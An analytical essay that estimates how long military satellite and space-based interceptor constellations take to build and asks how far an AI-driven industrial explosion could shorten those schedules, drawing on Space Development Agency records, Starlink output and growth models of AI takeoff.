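# Could an AI-driven industrial explosion speed up military space production?

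## What military space production involves and what an industrial explosion would be

Military space production is the design, manufacture, testing and launch of the satellites and weapons that armed forces use in orbit. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Some researchers argue that once AI can do human work, there could be an industrial explosion, in which factories and robots build more factories and robots until physical output doubles about once a year. If that happened, could a state that wanted thousands of military satellites or interceptors put them in orbit within a few years, instead of ten or more?

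The most ambitious case under discussion is the space-based interceptor, an orbiting weapon meant to destroy missiles in flight. The US government wants these weapons for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) explains that satellites would detect a launch and send out a warning with the missile's path. An interceptor already in orbit would then fire at the missile, ideally while its engines are still burning and before it can release a warhead or decoys. No operational system exists yet, but the Space Force has awarded 20 development contracts to 12 companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

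A space-based defense needs many interceptors because each one, in low orbit, spends most of its time too far from any given launch site to reach a missile. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calculated that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on the globe, which covers a single missile. For ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, put the number at about 7,800.

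A constellation is a group of satellites that work together as one system. The Space Development Agency (SDA), which the Pentagon established in 2019, is building one with at least 300 to 500 satellites to detect and track missiles from low orbit. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) follows the network's progress. The agency buys the satellites in batches called tranches and plans to award contracts for a new tranche every two years.

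### From requirements to replacement

NASA's systems engineering handbook divides a space project into phases. Between phases, managers decide whether to continue the project, require another attempt or end it. Military programmes use other names for the phases, but the order of the work is much the same.

Military space production begins with requirements, which set out what the system must do, for whom, and how well. For interceptors, these would include how many missiles to stop at once and how quickly. Early concept studies alone can last several years. Mistakes at this stage tend to surface much later, when other people have to fix them. In February 2023 the defence company Raytheon took on a contract for seven SDA tracking satellites, and later that year it asked to end the contract. It had understood the task as detecting and tracking missiles, and had not allowed for events such as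 a satellite losing its network link and having to run by itself. Handling such events required far more software than Raytheon had planned, and its officials did not believe they could write it and still meet the launch date.

Design turns the requirements into drawings, models and code. Engineers split a satellite into a bus and a payload. The bus is the spacecraft body with its power, propulsion and control systems, and the payload is the equipment that performs the mission. On a missile-warning satellite, the main payload is an infrared sensor. Satellites also need a ground segment, made up of the control centres, antennas and software that run them and pass their data to users. The SDA hoped to save time by relying on commercial buses, but those in its first operational tranche needed a good deal of unplanned work, including on their flight software, before they met the agency's requirements.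 NASA warns that significant changes are already becoming expensive by the end of preliminary design.

Next, the state needs parts, some of them specialised, including large and very sensitive infrared detectors, laser terminals for sending data between satellites, and electronics that can withstand radiation. An interceptor may also need solid-fuel rocket motors for fast manoeuvres. To turn a design into thousands of units, the state also needs a factory with tooling and test chambers. NASA's sequence has no separate phase for building a factory, which makes sense for an agency that mostly builds spacecraft one or two at a time, but for a large constellation this is a project in its own right.

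In assembly, technicians join the payload to the bus and load the software. Two kinds of test follow. A qualification test subjects an example of the design to greater stresses than it should meet, to show that the design will survive launch and space. An acceptance test is milder and checks each finished unit for faults of workmanship. A programme has to qualify a design only once, so qualification takes about as long for ten satellites as for ten thousand. Acceptance testing grows with the number of units, but a state can keep up by adding test chambers. NASA also calls for end-to-end tests at this stage, which run the spacecraft, ground system and data processing together. Integration means making parts, satellites, ground systems and users work as one system.

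Rockets then carry the satellites into orbit, usually in batches. Before a satellite can be used, operators must switch it on, calibrate it and check that it works. The SDA's demonstration satellites took longer to calibrate than expected, which was part of the reason the agency split a planned final exercise into a series of smaller demonstrations.

Finally, satellites wear out. The SDA's tracking satellites and CBO's notional interceptors both last about five years. CBO therefore assumed that the United States would need nearly 1,600 more interceptors every year after the first 7,800, according to the defence news site TWZ in *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Over two decades that comes to roughly 30,000 satellites, which helps explain why CBO found that interceptors would make up about 70 percent of the whole shield's acquisition cost.

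### Which stages can overlap

The stages can overlap. NASA (1994), a process document, describes the agency's life cycle as an idealisation because in practice some items are still in development while others are already in construction or test. Which stages can overlap depends on what each one needs from the others.

| Stage | Has to wait for | Can run alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A decision to explore the idea | Early technology research |
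| Design and software | A first set of requirements | Orders for slow-to-make parts |
| Factory build-out | A rough design and a production target | Detailed design, qualification tests |
| First assembly | Parts and a detailed design | Ground software |
| Qualification tests | A complete test unit | Factory build-out; early production, at some risk |
| Acceptance tests | Each finished unit | Assembly of later units |
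| Launch and checkout | Accepted units and a rocket | Production of later batches |
| Replacement | Satellites near the end of their life | Design of the next version |

A programme takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, which project managers call the critical path. Suppose that building the factory and qualifying the design each take two years and happen at the same time. Halving the construction time alone would save nothing, because the factory would sit idle for a year until the design was approved. A forecast that speeds up one stage and subtracts the time saved from the total will therefore often be wrong.

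Overlap also carries risk. The SDA awarded contracts for its first two operational tranches before the demonstration satellites had shown that their laser links worked as intended, and GAO objected that the agency did not yet know what would and would not work. The Pentagon answered that the demonstration had met its minimum goal, and GAO replied that the SDA had lowered that goal. GAO is open to moving fast and urges the Pentagon to copy leading companies, which design, test and revise in repeated cycles and let requirements change as results come in. Those cycles depend on test results arriving in time to shape the next version, and the SDA's timetable put that at risk.

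### The first unit and the full number

A constellation can reach an initial capability years before it has its full number of satellites. The average of over 12 years covers only the time to initial capability, as GAO made explicit in June 2026. The SDA launched its first demonstration satellites in 2023, but it plans to reach full warfighting capability only with a later tranche, which is due to start launching in 2029 and will need two earlier tranches working alongside it.

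At a steady production rate the relation is simple:

time to full number ≈ time to first working unit + (number needed ÷ units per year)

At 1,560 interceptors a year, building CBO's 7,800 would take five years, plus the time needed to produce the first one. Because each interceptor lasts five years, a constellation that gains a fixed number each year stops growing at five times that number. A factory making 1,000 a year could therefore keep at most 5,000 in orbit. To reach 7,800 in two years, a state would need to build 3,900 a year, two and a half times the rate it would later need for replacements.

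A factory system that made 500 interceptors a year could never keep more than 2,500 in orbit. If its output instead doubled every year, starting from 500, it would have made 7,500 by the end of its fourth year.

### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Today a country that keeps adding factories soon runs short of people to staff them. If AI and robots did the work, factories could produce the workforce for more factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes an array of factories that make parts for each other's machines, so that the array as a whole can reproduce even if no single robot can copy itself.

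An industrial explosion is related to the better-known intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI by AI, mostly through software and research. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial version to start later and, at first, to run more slowly. Office and research work leaves plenty of records for AI to learn from, while data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. Copying is also much slower in the physical world. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained it, but production of even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach the millions. For a space programme, the intelligence explosion would first speed up design and coding, which would shorten the wait for the first working unit. The industrial explosion would mainly raise the number of units produced per year. Neither would speed up qualification tests as directly,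 because the tests take place in the physical world and having more factories does not make them faster.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, laid out much of the argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He imagined AI systems coaching human workers through headsets and car factories converting to robot production, as American industry converted to arms production in the Second World War. The robots would then build more factories and robots, with a doubling time of under a year. In a note they called rough, Davidson and Hadshar named this process an "industrial explosion" and described its stages, from human workers directed by AI to robot factories and eventually nanotechnology. In August 2026 the physicist Damon Binder, now at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the case to general readers in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder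 2026). Binder used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other and estimated a doubling time of roughly a year.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these people know one another's work well. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting one of their two methods, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on the more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026). He also cites earlier estimates there in the same range, going back to one by the economist Robin Hanson in 2001, but they all share his central assumption of full automation. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that they are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he grants that they may be right. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, he notes that even on his own assumptions, the economy could not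 switch to rapid growth at once, because it currently makes too little machinery and raw metal.

### Why a rival's speed matters

Faster industrial growth matters to armed forces because their strength is relative to their rivals'. Binder notes that war planners funded early versions of the tables he uses to learn how fast industry could produce arms, and he argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. If two states grow at the same pace and one starts earlier, its output will be 2 raised to the power of (head start ÷ doubling time) times its rival's. A two-year head start therefore means four times the output if production doubles every year, but only about 5 percent more if it doubles every 30 years, which is closer to the current pace in rich countries.

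Shulman argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that a country that delayed would risk being overtaken and eventually disempowered by rivals with economies many times the size of its own (*Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*; AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans can). Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill go further in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), discussing whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether an economy twice the size of a rival's could bring a 30-year lead in technology.

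These claims are about industrial output, which does not by itself put weapons in orbit. A state with four times its rival's factories would still have to qualify an interceptor, launch it and make it work with the rest of the defense system. If that took six years, the rival could use the time to expand its own industry and build more missiles. CBO's 7,800 interceptors are meant to stop ten missiles, so even a small buildup could exceed their capacity.

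## Setting the baseline: how long a military constellation takes now

How much time AI could save depends on how long the work takes today, which varies a good deal with what one counts. The best-known figure is GAO's average of about 12 years for a US weapon programme to deliver. Because that average covers submarines and fighter jets as well as satellites, it is a poor guide to any particular constellation. But few of those programmes were planned to take 12 years, so the average is a reason for caution about much shorter schedules.

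Better evidence comes from constellations that already exist or are on order. The Space Development Agency buys hundreds of military satellites, and most of its dates are public. The forecast is about Golden Dome's interceptors, but they have almost no track record yet. SpaceX and Amazon show how fast a factory can build satellites for a commercial service.

### The Space Development Agency's record

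The Space Development Agency's demonstration batch, Tranche 0, had 28 satellites, one of which stayed on the ground as a software testbed. The first went up in April 2023 and the last in February 2024. The agency puts the gap between contract award and first launch at just over two years, but it awarded the first of those contracts in August 2020, so 31 months is more accurate.

Tranche 1 is the first batch meant for military operations. It has 158 satellites, more than five times as many as Tranche 0. Most are transport satellites, which relay data; the rest track missiles. According to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch 21 communications satellites for the Space Development Agency* (2026), the agency awarded the transport contracts in February 2022. It planned the first launch for September 2024, again 31 months after the award, but the launch took place on 10 September 2025, after 43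 months. The agency blames the one-year delay on late parts, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation* singles out laser terminals and encryption devices.

The agency meant to launch the whole tranche in about ten months. A second batch of 21 satellites followed in October 2025, but the agency then launched no more for nine months. A government shutdown had halted preparations for the next flight, and the satellites already in orbit had developed software and hardware faults. DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following months-long pause, tech issues* (2026) explains that the agency chose to fix the known faults on the ground before launching more satellites. Launches resumed in July 2026, and a fourth batch launched on 10 October, according to The News International's *SpaceX Falcon 9 launches 21 military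 satellites into orbit* (2026).

That brought the total to 84 of the 126 transport satellites. None of the 28 tracking satellites had flown. Their manufacturers' contracts set launch dates in April and June 2025, so by October 2026 the first launch was 18 months late.

| Tranche | Satellites | Contract award to first launch | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (demonstration) | 28, of which 27 launched | 31 months | All launched by February 2024 |
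| 1 | 158 | 31 months planned, 43 months taken | 84 launched, all of them transport |
| 2 | 254 in the original contracts | Not yet known | First launch due by September 2027 |
| 3 (tracking only) | 108 ordered | At least three years planned | In design, with launches due from 2029 |

The agency took 56 months from the contract award to launch 84 satellites. The launches began in September 2025 and took only the last 13 of those months, so counting from the first launch can make the program look faster than it was. The satellites were still not in regular service at the end of the 56 months. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to make another attempt to launch 21 data satellites* (2026) gives 2027 as the year when Tranche 1 should begin to provide operational capabilities, about five years after the award.

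Even counting from the contract award understates how long a wholly new system takes. The agency dates from 2019, and Tranche 1 drew on whatever it and its contractors had learned from Tranche 0. Measured from 2019, the first operational capability will have taken about eight years, and full warfighting capability, which needs Tranche 3, will take more than ten. Five years is therefore a fair estimate for the next batch from an organisation that already has contractors, a ground system and a previous generation in orbit, but eight is closer for a type of satellite that nobody has built before.

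### What the plans were worth

Announced dates need the same care. In June 2024, the schedules of both Tranche 1 tracking contractors showed that they would miss their launch dates. GAO found that the agency still described those launches as on schedule a month later. By January 2025, the first transport launch was expected in May at the earliest, and it slipped four months beyond that. On the day of that launch, DefenseScoop (2025) reported a plan for five more transport launches, one a month, with the last due by early 2026. Two of the five were still to come in October.

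GAO attributes part of the trouble to the agency's planning. The agency had no single schedule covering the satellites, the ground system and all the tranches, and relied on each contractor's schedule instead. It replied that every tranche is an independent programme and that one overall schedule would undermine the speed this independence allows. GAO's objection is stronger, because the tracking network cannot reach full capability until three tranches and the ground system all work.

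Tranche 1 took 1.4 times as long as planned to reach its first launch. One programme is weak evidence for a general correction, but a forecaster who has only an official date would do better to add 40 percent to the planned time than to accept the date.

The pace could still improve. The shutdown was bad luck, and some of the faults were ones that engineers will recognize next time. The agency expected to spend four to six months checking each batch in orbit, and the first two batches took longer. *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (Jewett, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the July batch was going through the same checks much faster. The agency has also dropped its fixed launch order. Federal News Network's *SDA resumes satellite launches after months-long pause* (2026) quotes the agency's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, as saying that whichever contractor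 is ready will now go first, and that Tranche 2 satellites need not wait for the end of Tranche 1.

The agency has so far managed 84 satellites in 13 months, or about 78 a year. If each satellite lasts five years, that rate could sustain at most about 390 in orbit. That is within the agency's original aim of 300 to 500 satellites, but well short of the 616 that GAO now lists for Tranches 1 to 3. The planned rate of 21 a month would have sustained about 1,260. CBO's interceptor constellation needs 1,560 new satellites a year just to replace the old ones, 20 times the agency's rate so far.

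### What the satellites cost

Prices are a rough guide to how much work goes into each satellite. The agency's transport contracts through Tranche 1 average about $14 million per satellite, including the makers' own ground equipment but not the launch. Tracking satellites cost about $47 million each through Tranche 2, more than three times as much.

The satellites have not become cheaper since. In July 2026 the agency ordered more of them for Tranche 3, at $955 million from L3Harris and $798 million from Sierra Space (Wolfe 2026, *L3Harris and Sierra Space Receive $1.75B for SDA Tranche 3, Tracking Layer*). The order covers 36 satellites, so each costs about $49 million (Aviation Week, *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats*).

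GAO found no clear trend in prices, although the agency had expected larger orders to bring them down through a learning curve. On a normal curve, the cost or labour per unit falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles, because workers and engineers get better at the job. But the agency adds new requirements in every tranche, and in 2023 the Pentagon's own cost analysts predicted that the constant redesign would send contractors back to the start of the curve. One contractor told GAO it would not bid again because it could not reuse enough of its earlier designs to make the profit it wanted.

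A state in a hurry could freeze a design and build thousands of copies, which would suit an automated factory well. But it could then no longer respond quickly when an enemy changed its missiles, and the agency buys in tranches partly so that it can.

### Golden Dome's interceptors

Forecasters have far less data on interceptors. The Pentagon has been looking at them since at least 2019, when a policy review directed the Space Development Agency to study the options. President Trump's January 2025 order made them a required part of Golden Dome. In April 2026 the Space Force named the 12 companies competing for interceptor contracts worth up to $3.2 billion, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, SpaceX and the newer weapons company Anduril. In August it was planning flight demonstrations for 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital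 Interceptors*).

By then the requirement had softened. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress in April that if interceptors in orbit were "not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it". He added that the Pentagon had other ways to do the job. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) treats this as a clear change of tone, and notes that many outside analysts expect the technology to work but worry about the cost of enough interceptors to be effective.

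Budget labels can also mislead. The Pentagon asked for $1.39 billion for "space-based interceptors" in fiscal year 2027, but according to the budget documents, the money would go to radio equipment and prototypes for a network that relays data between satellites. An interceptor constellation needs such a network, but the budget line is not a sign of interceptor production.

Golden Dome as a whole has firmer dates. In mid-November 2026 the Pentagon was aiming for an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and a finished system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that the programme had committed all its available funding and that its command system had passed several tests. Guetlein has said the shield can do without interceptors, so the Pentagon could meet both dates with none in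 orbit.

The money for later years is less certain. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the regular budget and another $17.1 billion through a one-off bill. Guetlein warned in August that a failure to agree on funding could put the whole programme at risk. In November the Senate's defense appropriators offered $9.4 billion on top of the regular request and called for an independent cost estimate, citing the gap between Guetlein's figure of $185 billion and CBO's $1.2 trillion. Part of that gap probably reflects a difference in scope, since CBO's estimate covers 20 years and includes a large interceptor constellation with regular replacements.

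So at the end of 2026 the interceptors are prototypes under contract. Their demonstration date is still only a plan, and the decision to produce them depends on cost.

### Starlink and Amazon

Commercial factories build satellites much faster. SpaceX announced its internet constellation, Starlink, in January 2015, flew two test satellites in February 2018 and launched the first batch of 60 in May 2019. In 2020 it told the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses satellite networks, that it was building 120 a month, or about 28 a week. By 2025 it said it was building about 70 a week, or more than 3,600 a year. If an interceptor were as easy to build as a Starlink satellite, a factory working at that rate could make CBO's 7,800 interceptors in a little over two years.

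Between 2020 and 2025, SpaceX's weekly satellite output grew two and a half times, doubling about every four years. The newer satellites weigh two to three times as much as the early ones, so by weight the doubling time was nearer two years. Although SpaceX had plenty of money and its own rockets, its output grew more slowly than the one-year doubling that Davidson, Hadshar and Binder expect of a whole automated economy. The comparison is not quite fair to them, because SpaceX had no reason to build satellites faster than it could launch them, and it relied on human workers.

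Amazon's experience suggests that Starlink's pace is not typical. The regulator approved Amazon's constellation of 3,236 satellites in July 2020, on condition that half were in orbit by July 2026. Amazon launched two prototypes in October 2023 and its first 27 production satellites in April 2025. It built a factory with a planned peak of five satellites a day, but by the end of 2025 it had 180 in orbit, an average of about five a week since the first production launch. Amazon had ample money, a finished factory and Starlink's example to follow, yet in January 2026 it asked the regulator for two more years, citing a shortage of rockets.

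### Why a commercial rate does not carry over

A Starlink satellite passes internet traffic between users and the ground. A tracking satellite has to pick out a faint, fast-moving source of heat against the Earth below, work out its path and send the result to commanders within moments. An interceptor has the even harder job of hitting the missile. A single chart of "satellites per week" for all of these would compare unlike machines. The threefold price difference within the agency's own purchases gives an idea of how unlike they can be.

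Some of the difference comes from parts that outsiders might expect to be the same. The agency's commercial buses, for example, needed more work than planned. One Tranche 1 contractor began with flight software that had worked only in a laboratory, and it missed its target of proving the software in space-like conditions by the final design review. The ground contractor hoped to reuse existing software, but that software did not meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. The contractor's estimate for that work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million.

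SpaceX also controls nearly all of its system, from the satellites and rockets to the ground stations. The agency splits its orders among several companies to avoid depending on one supplier, and then has to make their products work together. A government could copy SpaceX's arrangement by giving one company the entire job, but it would have no other supplier if that company failed.

Like SpaceX, the agency can tolerate losing a few satellites. Sandhoo told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an orbital ring of 21 transport satellites can work with 16 or 17. Less reliable interceptors can also be acceptable if the state builds enough spares.

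A planner also cannot assume that the fastest factory will be available. SpaceX helped build Tranche 0, and by July 2025 it was one of only two companies whose satellites had formed a laser link with another maker's. One of the two told GAO it had made a business decision to stay out of Tranches 1 and 2. That must have been SpaceX, because the other company, York Space Systems, is building for both. SpaceX is now one of the 12 interceptor companies, so its interest may have returned. But a government that needs a particular firm's production line may have to pay a great deal for it or take it by law.

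### A starting schedule for 7,800 interceptors

These records allow a rough estimate of how long CBO's constellation would take without an industrial explosion. Suppose the 2027 demonstrations go well and the Pentagon awards production contracts at the start of 2028. If the contractors match Tranche 1, the first interceptors will be in service five years later. The time to build the rest depends on the factory's production rate. The last row of the table below instead uses the 12-year average, counted from the January 2025 order.

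| Assumptions | First interceptors in service | All 7,800 in orbit | Years from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranche 1's pace, then Starlink's 2025 output | Early 2033 | Early 2035 | 8 |
| Tranche 1's pace, then 1,560 a year | Early 2033 | Early 2038 | 11 |
| Average weapon programme, then 1,560 a year | Early 2037 | Early 2042 | 15 |

The dates could be a year or so earlier, because a factory can keep producing while operators check the first units in orbit. They could also slip, because the interceptors, unlike Tranche 1, have no predecessor in orbit.

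Golden Dome's official completion date, 2035, matches only the top row. To meet that date with 7,800 interceptors, a new weapons factory would have to start production at the rate Starlink reached six years after its first batch. The middle row is a more reasonable baseline, though even its rate of 1,560 a year is far higher than any military satellite programme has achieved.

The first interceptor enters service about six years into the 11-year timeline, and production takes the other five. If an industrial explosion made factories ten times as productive and changed nothing else, production would take six months, and the whole timeline would still be about six and a half years.

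## Choosing what kind of AI progress to assume

Most of those six and a half years go into design, software, testing and checkout, and an AI that is good at one of these may do little for another. Forecasters therefore have to start by stating which abilities they assume AI will have and when. Researchers use the term "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the economy. They disagree about how long it would last and how soon changes in factories would follow changes in software.

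### Three stages of industrial growth

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. It watches employees through cameras and microphones they wear, and advises them as they work. It also reorganises factories and coordinates large projects, adjusting the plan as work proceeds. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at planning and instruction. But people can only work so efficiently, so this stage provides a one-time gain.

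In the second stage, robots gradually take over the physical work until they can do all of it, including making more robots. Many of the first ones may be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think that early robots might specialise in building other robots, since that would be so profitable. A military planner would have to choose between using a factory to make interceptors and using it to add industrial capacity. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction labour at first, so satellites could become more expensive before they became cheaper.

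The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things, such as bacteria, can copy themselves faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar think that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Nobody has built such machines, so a schedule for the 2030s should leave them out unless it also assumes that AI invents them first.

### The tenfold estimate in a satellite factory

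Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a 2x gain from more productive workers, a 3x gain from better-run firms and a 2x gain from more people doing manual work to get 12x, which they round to 10x. Their estimate covers the whole economy, and a satellite factory would probably gain less from some of these changes than from others.

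The figure for workers is based on studies of mostly manual jobs. A worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best one in 700, would produce 1.6 times the average according to one study and 1.9 times in another. A doubling therefore assumes that AI could bring everyone slightly past that level. Satellite technicians follow written procedures, with inspections along the way, and nobody can physically repair their work in orbit, so coaching might do more to prevent faults than to speed up assembly. That would still be valuable, since faults in orbit were partly why the Space Development Agency stopped launching for nine months.

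Better management would probably help more. Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations because AI can improve a firm's planning much faster than its equipment. Poor planning has delayed the agency's programme considerably. But a firm that is already among the best has less room to improve, so a forecaster who starts from Starlink's production rate and multiplies it by 3 for better management is counting much of the same gain twice.

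The last factor is based on the assumption that office workers move into manual jobs once AI has taken over their old ones. Doubling may be the limit for a whole economy's manual workforce, but a single programme can hire from all the others. A state could multiply its satellite workforce tenfold without any AI if it paid enough. It would then have to train the new workers, give them security clearances and provide them with workbenches and tools. Adding a night shift would reduce the number of extra benches and tools needed.

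The factors also overlap, because good workers tend to gather in good firms. Suppose a satellite maker gained 1.5 times from its workers, 2 times from management and 1.5 times from extra staff. Its output would rise to 4.5 times its original level. At that multiple, the agency's recent rate of 78 satellites a year would become about 350. Even the full tenfold gain would give only 780, half of what CBO's interceptor constellation needs for replacements alone. To produce thousands of interceptors in the first stage, a state would also have to build many more factories.

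### Why software should move first

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later than software growth, because of a lack of data on manual work, and to be slower once it starts. One reason it would be slower is that robots improve more slowly than AI. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and robot technology every one to four. The range for robots is wide because Goldman Sachs first forecast that costs would fall 15 to 20 percent a year and later estimated a fall of 40 percent.

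The gap may be larger than they thought. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much computing power as the year before to train a model of the same capability. At that rate, efficiency doubles in less than five months.

Feedback also takes longer in the physical world. Training an AI system takes months, but a new factory takes one to two years to build and can't start making machines for the next one until it is finished. If Epoch AI's trend continued, AI training would become 36 times more efficient during two years of construction.

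The physical loops are slower, but they may be more likely to keep AI progress accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a 50 percent chance that better software alone could do this, compared with 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so further improvements get harder, whereas a second chip factory need not be harder to build than the first. Davidson and MacAskill make a similar claim about industry in general in their conversation for Forethought.

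### Could better designs be enough?

If software does advance first, it might give a state a military lead before its industry has grown much. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. A short post called *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* argues that if technology advanced 30 times faster than it has recently, a military that took three years to adopt it would be using equipment about 90 years out of date. A small group with the latest technology might then spend as little as $10 billion to defeat a force that spends $1 trillion a year.

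The $10 billion is a guess, and a new weapon is useless until it is built. At the price the Space Development Agency now pays for tracking satellites, $10 billion would buy about 200. So the argument works for space weapons only if the new designs are much cheaper or a state needs far fewer of them.

Better software might reduce the number of interceptors a state needs. The number required falls roughly with the square of the distance each one can cover in time. Suppose a missile's engines burn for three minutes, and the defence spends the first minute detecting the launch, working out the path and deciding to fire. The interceptor then has two minutes to fly. If better software halved that first minute, the interceptor would have 25 percent more time and could reach about 25 percent farther. The constellation could then shrink by 36 percent, from 7,800 interceptors to about 5,000, with no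 change to their hardware.

Faster interceptors would reduce the number further, but speed is harder to improve, because doubling the speed a rocket can gain means squaring the ratio of its fuelled weight to its empty weight. AI might find better fuels and lighter structures, but engineers would still have to build and test-fire rockets that use them.

In this example, a weapon with two minutes to reach its target gains a lot from an extra 30 seconds. That weakens a broader argument against expecting a revolution. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that, given political and military realities, AI's better and faster decisions would matter less to security than one might think. That may well be right about a long war or a diplomatic crisis.

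### The case for a human pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world at about the speed of earlier major technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so AI cannot remove them by improving itself. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that even self-improving AI would follow this pattern. As evidence of slow adoption, he noted that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users, had been using its more capable reasoning models on a given day.

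Consumer habits are a weak guide to how a weapons programme would adopt AI, because a government can require its contractors to use it. Rules and old equipment are more serious obstacles. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation and the need to fit new systems into existing ones among the things that would slow economic automation, however fast the models improved. The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules, which caused unexpected problems for the Space Development Agency's ground contractor, are an example. AI could rewrite the contractor's code quickly, but officials would still have to approve it.

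Experiments take time too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that even AI research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and that a shortage of either could slow it. Spacecraft engineers also need vacuum chamber tests, engine firings and test flights.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. He argues that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a delay of that length is very important when estimating whether a constellation will take four years or eleven.

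Binder also argues that if AI could not do one task in 20 and people still had to perform it, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers could move over from the other 19. This works for tasks limited by the number of workers, but a long vacuum test or four months of checks in orbit would take just as long with 20 times the staff.

### A model with both feedback and bottlenecks

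*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, May 2026) models both the feedback loops and the bottlenecks. It uses the common assumption in growth economics that research produces new ideas, but good ideas become harder to find. In one feedback loop, progress in one research sector, such as software, makes research in other sectors more productive. In the other, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are stronger than the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

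A much simpler example with one sector shows how this works:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × (rise in difficulty ÷ rise in research effort)

Suppose technology takes one year to double. The doubling makes AI researchers twice as productive, which doubles the research effort, but it also makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. The next doubling then takes nine months, the one after that about seven, and so on. An infinite number of these doublings would take four years in total, and economists call the end point a singularity. If each doubling instead made the next one 2.5 times as hard, each would take 25 percent longer than the last and growth would keep slowing.

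No real economy can grow infinitely large, so a singularity in a model means that growth becomes extremely fast until it meets some limit the model leaves out.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 percent automated, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks, as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough. That is a big condition, because Narayanan and Kapoor dispute how fast AI will take over real work.

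*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. It does so because simpler models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Taken literally, this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's best-known researchers. The distinction also matters for satellites, because a million copies of an AI that writes good flight software will not produce a better infrared detector if none of them can design one.

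The simulation's six years begin when software research is fully automated. If that happened at the start of 2028, the singularity would come by the start of 2034. Interceptors ordered in early 2028 and built at Tranche 1's pace would have been in service for a year by then. Growth would speed up well before 2034, but much of the interceptors' design and testing would take place in an economy not very different from today's.

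### Where AI and robots stand in late 2026

AI companies have automated a growing part of software research, but not yet all of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic's model, Claude, now leads 26 percent of the company's AI R&D, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share was under 1 percent in February 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an outside check is valuable.

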